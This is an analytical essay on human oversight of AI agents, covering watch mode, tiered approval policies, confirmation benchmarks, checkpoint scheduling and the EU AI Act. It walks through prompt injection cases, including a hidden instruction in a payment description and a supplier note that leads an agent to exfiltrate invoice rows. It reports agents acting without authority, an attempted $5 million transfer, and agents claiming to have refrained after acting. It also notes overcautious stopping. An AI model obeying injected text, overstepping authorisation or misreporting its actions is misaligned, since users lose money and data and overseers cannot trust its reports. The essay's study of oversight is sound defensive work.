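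The study had no comparison group that drove without reminders, so it can't show whether the reminders caused this or merely failed to prevent it. The escalation figures also depend heavily on a few people. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 warnings that ran through the full sequence until Autopilot locked the driver out. It's also unclear whether the new habits were more dangerous. Long lapses are riskier than short ones, so a reminder that breaks up a long lapse may do some good. IIHS adds that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

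The other study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders. Its members did not become more distracted, but they were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. The researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways, so they couldn't attribute the difference to the software.

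An earlier study of the same system found a similar decline in attention over time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, people were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Harkey blames the way reminders train drivers, arguing that if the system counts nudging the wheel every few seconds as paying attention, drivers will learn to do that.

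Reminders can therefore lead drivers to do only what the sensor accepts. They are useful for finding a driver who has fallen asleep, but much less useful for keeping a driver interested in the road. Camera systems require drivers to look at the road, which is closer to the real task than nudging the wheel on a straight road. Neither study compared cameras with steering-wheel sensors, so they don't establish that cameras keep people more attentive over months.

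### Watch mode

In January 2025, OpenAI introduced a presence check in Operator, the browser agent from the dark-pattern experiment. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this check as "watch mode." On certain websites, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume after returning. OpenAI doesn't state how long the user had to be inactive before Operator paused. When OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May, it kept the watch-mode requirement for high-risk sites (OpenAI, 2025).

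ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, applied the check for longer. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). This was sensible because an agent that has read someone's mail can still reveal it later on a site that looks harmless.

OpenAI lists watch mode as a defence against three risks: prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message; mistakes by the agent; and harmful requests from the user. A user who is watching may notice something odd in the first two cases and stop the agent. It is hard to see how her presence helps in the third, because she has no reason to stop a task she asked for. At most, watch mode would keep her from running many such tasks at once.

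In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that on sensitive sites the agent would pause unless the user kept the tab active. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tried this on GitHub and on a banking site. The agent kept going on both, even when he switched to another application. Two informal tests are weak evidence of how often the feature worked, and the sites may not have been on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* limits the pause to "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". But a user who had read Stuckey's description could reasonably have expected it to cover her bank, and she would have had to leave the tab to find out that it didn't.

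OpenAI has since discontinued the products that had watch mode. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, though older text further down still describes watch mode. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Their successor is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that the product can stay with a project for hours.

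OpenAI has reversed the rule for ChatGPT Work when it uses a browser on a remote computer. The agent keeps working after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, for example before a payment. The page doesn't mention watch mode, although the agent can work on signed-in sites such as a utility account. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that it might revisit the feature, and presumably did so because few people would sit through hours of work they had delegated to save time.

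Other current browser agents leave watching to the user. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that users can follow the agent and annotate the page, but they don't have to. Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome to stay alert and to stop the task at once if Claude opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. This is good advice for someone who is watching, but it doesn't help a user who has wandered off or provide a way to detect her absence.

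### Presence without understanding

Watch mode tested whether the user was there. It would have caught the mailbox user who went to lunch, and probably the one who switched tabs to write her report. It would not have caught someone who kept the page on screen while talking on the phone, as long as she occasionally moved the mouse, or someone who approved every request without reading it. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, even people who were watching Operator reported no awareness of the dark pattern in two-thirds of cases.

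OpenAI's Operator system card reports that the agent asked for 92 per cent of the confirmations it should have and refused 94 per cent of a set of high-risk tasks. OpenAI published no comparable figure for watch mode, either in that document or in the two later ones.

The four links between a harmful action and a stop show what such a figure might look like. In the earlier example, the user saw 60 per cent of flagged actions in time and stopped 26 per cent of harmful ones overall. If a presence requirement raised the 60 per cent to 90, the total would be

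0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

That is a real gain, but she would still miss most of the harm. The gain would also disappear if the extra hours at the screen made her careless. If she recognised only 35 per cent of the harmful actions she saw, instead of half, the total would fall back to 0.27.

OpenAI or an outside researcher could have tested this by planting dangerous actions in two groups of sessions, one with watch mode and one without. The tester would need to record how often the agent paused when the user left, and how often users who stayed stopped a planted action. A high first rate would show that the sensor worked, but only the second rate is relevant to safety.

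A system can also ask for a response that is harder to give without thinking. When a car offers to change lanes, IIHS requires the driver to confirm with a deliberate action specific to that manoeuvre and distinct from ordinary driving, such as using the turn signal or glancing over the shoulder. By that standard, clicking "continue" is a poor attention check for an agent, because the user clicks the same button for everything. The mailbox agent could ask her to type the number of messages it is about to delete. She would have to find "4,000" on the screen, though she could copy it without considering whether that was too many. If the agent asked this before every small step, she would soon do it as automatically as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel.

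IIHS's rules for cruise control suggest that an agent should check for the user's attention again before resuming after a pause. Under those rules, a car that has stopped in traffic for two minutes should not set off again until the driver takes a deliberate action. Similarly, an agent that paused because its user was away should not resume just because the mouse moved, since the user may have come back only to fetch her phone.

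### Cameras at the desk

Gaze tracking could help detect whether a user who is present is also paying attention. A webcam might show that her eyes never reached the list of messages before she clicked "approve", and the harness could then reject her approval. Many people would reasonably object, because a camera that can follow her eyes can also record her face, her home and anyone who walks past. The gaze data, combined with the screenshots that agents already take, could show which parts of a private letter she lingered over. An employer might also keep the recordings to judge how hard she works, and she may not feel free to refuse the tracking.

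One reply is that the system needs very little of this information. Software on the user's own computer could turn each image into a yes or no and delete it at once. European law already sets similar limits on distraction warning systems in cars, which may not keep data beyond what they need to function or share it with third parties, and must delete it immediately after processing. Where such limits are enforced, they answer much of the objection. But a user can't easily verify what her employer's software does with the images, and a later update could change it.

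Defenders can also point out that a distracted driver can kill a stranger in seconds, which is a strong reason to accept a camera in the car. Most agents supervised from a desk don't pose that danger, and many can wait for an answer, whereas a car on a motorway can't. A developer could use the camera only for the few approvals where a user's mistake would do serious damage, and offer people who refuse it another safeguard, such as a second reviewer.

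The benefit is also unproven. Gaze didn't reliably distinguish success from failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and a webcam would probably measure gaze less precisely than their smart glasses did. A webcam could still show that a user approved a deletion without looking at the screen, but so could the time between the request and the click, which is much simpler to measure.

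## Sorting an agent's actions by risk

To save the strictest checks for a few actions, developers usually use a tiered policy, which sorts actions into risk tiers and treats every action in a tier the same way. The agent might take the safest actions silently, take others and notify the user, ask before taking risky ones, and never take the most dangerous. If the sorting is good, the user gets few requests and most of them are worth reading.

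### Building a tiered policy

OpenAI rated Operator's actions by how much harm they could do to the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, since a mistake such as buying the wrong shoes would be annoying. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and OpenAI barred it from trading stocks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses almost the same criteria, which it calls impact and reversibility.

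For an agent that works in someone's mailbox, it also helps to rate an action's reach, meaning whether it affects anyone besides the user, and how clearly she has authorised it. A policy could then go through these rules in order and apply the first one that fits:

1. Forbid the action if it could do serious harm, the user can't reliably undo it, and she hasn't explicitly asked for it.
2. Ask if the action could do serious harm, if it affects other people and she can't undo it, or if it goes beyond the task she set.
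3. Notify her if the action changes anything.
4. Allow everything else.

Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to read a contract and draft a reply to the client about renewing it. The agent reads the file, saves a draft and prepares to send it. It also notices an unpaid deposit in the contract and prepares to transfer the money.

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can she undo it? | Reach | Authorisation | Tier |
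|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contract | Minor | Nothing to undo | Her own files | Explicit | Allow |
| Save the draft | Minor | Yes, by deleting it | Her own files | Explicit | Notify |
| Email the client | Moderate | No | The client | None, since she asked only for a draft | Ask |
| Pay the deposit | Serious | Not reliably | Her bank and the payee | None | Forbid |

If the supervisor had named the payee and the amount, the agent would ask before paying. Risk also depends on the file as well as the action, because reading a list of passwords could do far more harm than reading a contract.

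Whether a user can undo an agent's action also depends on where she is. If the mail program holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a user at lunch can't take back a bad email that she could have stopped from her desk. An oversight policy should count an action as reversible only if the user can still undo it when she returns. Moving a message to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days would usually qualify.

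Adding up a score for each criterion can let a dangerous action through, because low scores offset high ones. Suppose a developer scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and makes the agent ask when the total reaches 7. Permanently deleting the only copy of a contract scores 3 for harm and 3 for irreversibility. But it affects nobody else's files, and the user did say "delete old mail", so the other criteria score 0. The total is 6, and the agent deletes the contract without asking.

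The policy also needs a rule for actions that nobody has rated. Huang and Zhou's design checks prohibitions first, then automatic approvals, and sends any remaining action to a person. A new tool therefore triggers approval requests until someone rates it, which is annoying but safe.

### Who assigns the tier

Fixed rules attached to tools are the most predictable option. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a policy should specify which tools are high-impact, and that the model shouldn't guess this from the wording of a request. The harness can then stop every call to a payment tool, whatever the model writes. But it can't apply rules to actions it doesn't recognise, such as the deletions hidden inside tidy.py. Operator worked with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, so a payment could be indistinguishable from any other click to the surrounding software.

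A model that rates the risk of its own actions can tell that a click will pay for something, because it has read the page. But the same mistakes can affect both its actions and its ratings. If it takes messages from the user's lawyer for junk, it will probably also rate deleting them as harmless. A malicious email that gets it to send money may also lead it to believe that the user has already agreed.

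A separate risk estimator, usually another model, won't necessarily repeat the agent's mistake, especially if it sees the user's instruction and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* objects that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the estimator's too. The paper also surveyed 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 used written policies, but none adjusted its approval requests to an estimate of risk. Claude Code now comes close, since its auto mode leaves most approval decisions to a classifier.

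The user knows best which contract matters, but she is not well suited to writing the rules. In the simulated working day described earlier, standing rules blocked less overreach than decisions made at the time. A model could draft the rules for her, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites a system whose generated rules covered only 71 per cent of the constraints needed.

Until 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replacement that combines OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions with further rules that outside developers can set. OpenAI can now change its rules quickly, without retraining the model. The change also made it possible for users to set stricter rules for themselves, although OpenAI didn't offer that at launch. But the model receives the policy as written instructions, so the user's protection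 depends on the model following them.

### How often agents ask when they should

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave its model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. In those five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and ordered the wrong food. Because the test covered only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious mistakes could plausibly be from 2 to 11 per cent.

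An approval request would help with some of these mistakes more than others. If the request names the recipient, the user has a fair chance of noticing that it's the wrong person, but she will catch a wrong date on a reminder only if she checks it. The mailbox policy above would have let the agent remove the labels and only notify her, unless the developer had counted lost labels as serious harm.

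OpenAI then measured Operator's confirmation recall, which averaged 92 per cent over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI also claims that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 per cent, but gives no calculation alongside the claim.

Recall measures whether the agent asks, not whether the user answers correctly. If Operator asks for confirmation before 92 per cent of its mistakes and the user refuses half of those, confirmations prevent 46 per cent of all its mistakes. To prevent 90 per cent, as OpenAI claims, the user would have to refuse nearly 98 per cent of the mistakes put to her. If she did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, confirmations would prevent about 13 per cent. The real figure may well be higher than 13 per cent, because a wrong recipient is probably easier to spot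 than a dangerous command.

Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessarily, so an agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions need approval and it asks about 46 of them, for a recall of 92 per cent. If it also asks about a tenth of the other 950, the user gets 141 requests, and only about a third of them are necessary.

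For ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, OpenAI separated the most serious actions from the rest. The agent asked for confirmation before 100 per cent of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. Across all actions that required confirmation, it asked 91.0 per cent of the time, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Most of the missed requests therefore involved less critical actions, where misses are most acceptable under a tiered policy.

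OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores (1.00 is perfect) for four models.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
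| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A second-hand summary by Tabbit gives GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93. The general score has barely changed across these models. A payment score of 1.00 may be rounded up, so an agent with that score could still fail to ask about one payment in 250. Where payments go through a separate tool, a rule in the harness can remove that remaining risk.

Respecting the user's wishes also takes more than asking at the listed moments. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still rarely. It reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. However, OpenAI warns in its developer guide that Astra asks more questions when the answer could change the result, and may stop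 when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. If the user is away when it stops, the task stays unfinished until she returns.

### Whether models know when not to act

The tests of confirmation recall cover types of action that OpenAI had listed in advance. An agent also needs to stop when it learns something that makes an ordinary action wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

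Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5 per cent of pairs correct, practically level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 per cent. The average was 45.7 per cent. Models correctly completed about 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59 per cent of those where they shouldn't. Models that were better at completing tasks were not better at holding back when they should.

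The models were no more careful when an action would change something, which is the most troubling result for tiered policies. They correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only involved getting information. If the acting model assigns the tier, it has to treat a deletion differently from a search, and these models showed little sign of doing so on their own. In one case three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

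Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the tasks where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed to have refrained. This is worse than an ordinary mistake for a user who reads only the final message, because she has no reason to check. In another 17.8 per cent, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that it was stopping. Liu and colleagues reasonably count these cases as failures, but such failures do much less damage, so the benchmark's scores overstate how often the agents would have caused harm.

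The tasks are also artificial. A model generated them, though human reviewers judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. Half of the tasks called for restraint, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Each agent tried each task once, and the benchmark didn't cover GPT-5.6 or Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame agents' lack of restraint on the way developers measure them. They cite a finding that graders of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. A developer who optimises for such scores has no reason to teach the agent restraint. The two researchers propose a check outside the model that runs before each tool call and looks for three gaps: required information is missing, the agent can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or nobody has authorised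 a high-impact action. It then requests the missing information, runs one verification, or requests approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the check blocked between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left between 75 and 92 per cent of authorised scenarios usable, depending on the configuration.

### Asking only when untrusted text matters

A policy can also rate an action by the source of the information behind it. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to defend against prompt injection and leaks of private data. In one example, an attacker uses a payment app to send the user a small payment with an instruction hidden in its description. When the user asks the agent about recent transactions, the agent reads the description and sends the attacker 100 dollars.

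RTBAS labels each piece of text in the agent's history as trusted or untrusted, and as confidential or not. Before a tool call, it checks the labels of the information the call depends on against a security policy. If the policy permits the call, it goes ahead without asking the user. Otherwise, the user decides whether to allow it.

A language model reads its whole history at once, so anything in it might have influenced the next action. If one untrusted web page tainted everything after it, the agent would soon be asking about every step. RTBAS therefore uses a screener to pick out the parts of the history that the next step needs. RTBAS hides the rest from the model and applies only the labels of the parts that remain. The screener is either a second language model or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output.

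On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated the security policy, and agents under attack completed about 2 per cent fewer tasks with it than without it. In a separate test of accidental leaks, its decisions about when to proceed without asking matched an ideal judge's on all but one task.

Those are strong results against the threats RTBAS is designed for, but the source of the information is only part of the risk. If the user writes "delete mail older than a year" and the agent reads "year" as "month", no untrusted text is involved, and the deletion could go through without a request for approval. The method also suits a mailbox poorly. Other people wrote nearly everything in it, so even a harmless action may need approval if it depends on the content of an email. Zhong, Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary tasks sometimes need untrusted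 information, as when an agent buys the ingredients listed on a recipe site, and they leave the decision to the user, whose protection then depends on her answer.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A tiered policy that rates actions one at a time can permit every step towards a result that the user has forbidden. For example, if the agent may pay up to £50 without asking, it can make 40 payments of £49 and spend £1,960. The harness can prevent this by keeping a running total. Huang and Zhou recommend budget caps and limits on the rate of tool calls because actions that are safe one by one may be dangerous together.

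A running total doesn't help when the danger lies in how the steps are connected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the filename looks ordinary, so even a careful user has no reason to refuse unless she knows what is in the file.

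The paper's system shows the combined consequence in the approval request by using a recorder outside the agent that logs every tool call and its effects. When the agent creates a file, the system records which sources it drew on, and the new file inherits their history. The request then quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the logged events behind that statement and decide whether the action breaks her restriction.

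Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the request, 20 people for each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
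| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence was associated with a further drop of about 8 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of nearly 20 points to a rise of nearly 4, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The two fullest versions each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. That is disappointing for a design meant to connect distant steps, although 30 decisions are too few to be conclusive. The full log and the new design also took at least twice as long to read as a short description, which a user with dozens of requests may not tolerate.

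The same system can block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, agents under attack carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs when nothing stopped them. When the system blocked every action that it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess, the counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the recorder missed some of the agent's activity, the system found only 64 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to about 77 per cent.

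Most of the system's alerts would be false in ordinary use, where violations are rare. In the tests, where half of the cases were violations, about 96 per cent of alerts were correct. The system caught 89 per cent of violations and raised false alerts on about 4 per cent of legitimate actions. At those rates, if 2 in 1,000 actions were violations, it would raise about 43 alerts, fewer than 2 of them correct.

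### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a whole system by its use, rather than classifying each action. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. This category covers listed uses such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure, with some exceptions, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary mailbox agent generally falls outside it, even if the agent can delete the only copy of a contract. If a company used a similar agent to rank job applications, Article 14 would normally apply, although a tiered policy might let the agent read an application without asking for approval.

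Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly and ignore or override it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

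Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't specify what share of problems an overseer must catch or how long they can look away. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In the earlier survey, developers who had heard of security problems were no more careful than those who hadn't.

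These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

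## Calculating when a question is worth the interruption

A tiered policy makes an agent ask before every action of a certain kind, regardless of what the user is doing. A developer can instead weigh how much each question would disrupt the user against the harm it might prevent. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on how well the user will judge the request.

### Act, ask or do nothing

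*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this calculation for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in her calendar. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. For each message she opened, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted an appointment. It then chose whether to create one, ask her, or do nothing by picking the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

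Horvitz puts values on a scale from 0 to 1. These ones are invented:

| Option | She wants the appointment | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If g is the probability that she wants the appointment, acting is worth g on average, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1g, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5g. LookOut should therefore do nothing when g is below 33 per cent, ask between 33 and 89 per cent, and act above that.

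These thresholds depend on the user's attention, because a question disrupts her more when she is concentrating on a report. Lowering both values for asking by 0.15 narrows the range in which LookOut should ask to between 58 and 72 per cent. If they fall by more than 0.2, LookOut should never ask, and should act whenever g is above 67 per cent. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also bothers a busy user more, which raises the threshold for acting again.

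Guessing is acceptable for a calendar entry she can delete in a second. If the wrong action were a ruinous deletion, scored at −100 on the same scale, the agent would need to be 99.9 per cent sure before acting without asking.

Horvitz's account doesn't include the case where the program asks and the user gives the wrong answer. That was reasonable for LookOut, because people generally know whether they want an appointment, but they are much less reliable at knowing whether "python3 tidy.py" will delete a contract.

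### A rule for a fallible reviewer

A simple rule can include the reviewer's mistakes. It is only an illustration, and its dollar figures are invented. Let p be the probability that an action is a harmful mistake, H the harm it would do, q the reviewer's catch rate, c the cost of her attention and w the cost of the delay. The expected costs are

acting: p × H

asking: p × (1 − q) × H + c + w

Asking is cheaper than acting when

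p × q × H > c + w

Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1,000 of harm, and asking a reviewer about it costs $5 in attention and delay. A perfect reviewer prevents $10 of harm on average, so the question is worth asking. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's hired testers did, prevents only $1.36, which is less than the question costs. Asking breaks even when the reviewer catches 50 per cent of dangerous actions.

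Asking the weak reviewer has an expected cost of $13.64, made up of $8.64 in harm that she misses and $5 in attention and delay. Acting without asking costs less, at $10, but is still a poor option, so the developer should look for another safeguard. If holding the action for an hour cost $1 and prevented 60 per cent of the harm, the expected cost would fall to $5. If no cheaper protection exists and the action is worth less than $10 to the user, the agent should leave the job undone.

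A question can pass the test and still leave the user badly protected. If the possible harm is $10,000, the weak reviewer prevents $13.60 of loss on average, well above $5, but the expected loss from the mistakes she misses is still $86.40.

The rule leaves out false refusals. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless actions and each refusal costs $20, that adds about $1 to the cost of asking. A larger problem is that nobody knows p very precisely. With a perfect reviewer, the question is worth $2 if p is 0.2 per cent and $20 if p is 2 per cent. For rare and serious actions, a fixed rule to ask is often safer than a calculation based on a guess.

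The catch rate also depends on how many questions the agent asks. Suppose it sends 20 requests a day, each about an action with an expected harm of $10, and the user catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. The requests prevent $120 of harm and cost $100. The developer then adds requests for 20 more actions with the same expected harm, since each seems to prevent $6 of harm for $5. But with 40 requests, the user's catch rate drops to 40 per cent, so the requests prevent $160 of harm and cost $200, which leaves her worse off than she was with 20. A developer who uses the rule should therefore include the effect of each new request on her answers to the others.

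### Where to put checks in a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop during a long task and have the user check its progress. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

Participants mostly went through the same cycle. They checked whether the result matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

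The researchers turned this cycle into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. Each step has a probability of success, and after one mistake, everything that follows is wrong until someone fixes it. Let V(i) be the lowest expected time needed to finish once the user has confirmed step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake up to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

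The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The user inspects steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The remaining time is counted from step m − 1, the last step the user knows to be right. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible positions j of the next check.

This formula is recursive, because its value at one step depends on its values at other steps. Dynamic programming solves it by starting at the last step, where a check is required, and working backwards, storing each result. Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of the calculation, because someone has to correct each mistake wherever the checks are placed.

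The end of their five-step example is short enough to work by hand. Steps 4 and 5 each succeed 85 per cent of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. From step 4, the only possible check is at step 5:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)) ≈ 1.53

V(4) is on both sides because a mistake at step 5 sends the user back to step 4. From step 3, she can check next at step 5 or at step 4:

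T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V(4)) ≈ 2.39

T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × V(4) + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(3)) ≈ 2.96

In the first of these lines, 0.15 is the chance that the first mistake happens at step 4. If it does, she inspects one step and the agent redoes two. The chance that it happens at step 5 is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and in that case she inspects two steps and the agent redoes one. V(3) is the smaller total, 2.39, so she should skip the check at step 4. With the other times unchanged, that check would save time only if confirming took less than about a third of a unit.

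### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants supervised a simulated agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps in shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. With the intermediate checks, the average time per task fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54 per cent), and 39 participants (81 per cent) preferred them.

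Nearly all the saving came from early mistakes, for which total time fell by about 29 per cent. It fell by about 2 per cent for mistakes in the middle and rose by 4.5 per cent for late ones. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, but only about two-thirds of runs would contain one at the success rates the researchers gave the model, so the study's design somewhat favoured intermediate checks.

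It also doesn't show that people benefit from the model's exact schedule, because nobody tried a different set of intermediate checks. In simulations, the schedule was slightly faster than checks placed at random at the best frequency. A developer who picks a sensible number of checks may therefore get most of the benefit without the dynamic programme.

### What the model leaves out

The model minimises time and does not account for harm. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, its schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70 per cent of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each succeeded 99 per cent of the time. A single final check is fine for image editing, but if one of the 16 steps transfers money, the user would find out about a wrong payment only after the agent had finished.

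Accounting for harm can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose step 5 emails the finished document to a client, and sending a document spoiled at step 4 does harm worth h units of the user's time. Without a check at step 4, each attempt adds an expected harm of 0.15h units. Checking there is better once h exceeds about 3.8 units, and a wrong email could easily do more harm than that.

A check placed after a step can't prevent harm from that step, so Zhou and colleagues' model suits work that the agent can redo. An action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, needs an approval request first. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model's costs and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

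The model also assumes the user is present. If she needs two extra units of time to respond to each check, the costs from step 3 rise to about 5.1 for checking at step 5 and 7.4 for checking at step 4. This favors postponing checks even more, because the model includes her absence only as a delay.

Intermediate checks may not save much of a user's attention even when she is present. In the study, the agent's execution took up 78 per cent of the total time, and the user could in principle have done something else during it. The checks increased the time participants spent confirming, and saved time mainly by reducing diagnosis and repeated work. A user who wants to go to lunch may reasonably prefer a slower task with one check at the end, provided nothing in the task can do lasting damage.

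The model also does not allow for wrong judgements. In the first study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model treats every step before a successful check as correct, so a missed error would also make later diagnosis start in the wrong place.

### Grouping requests

An agent with several questions can put them to the user together. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) gives a way to decide when this is worthwhile, by comparing the harm of interrupting someone now with the harm of leaving a message until she would have looked anyway.

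Suppose that a waiting request costs the user ten cents a minute because the agent is idle, and that she normally looks at its window in 20 minutes. Alerting her now saves $2. The software estimates a 30 per cent chance that she is writing, when an interruption costs $8, and a 70 per cent chance that she is browsing, when it costs $1. The expected cost is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1, or $3.10, so the request should wait. If three such requests are waiting, one alert about all of them saves $6. Even if the longer alert costs $4.50, it is now worth sending. (The cost of interruption also differs between people, according to a survey described in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), so a developer shouldn't set one figure for everybody.)

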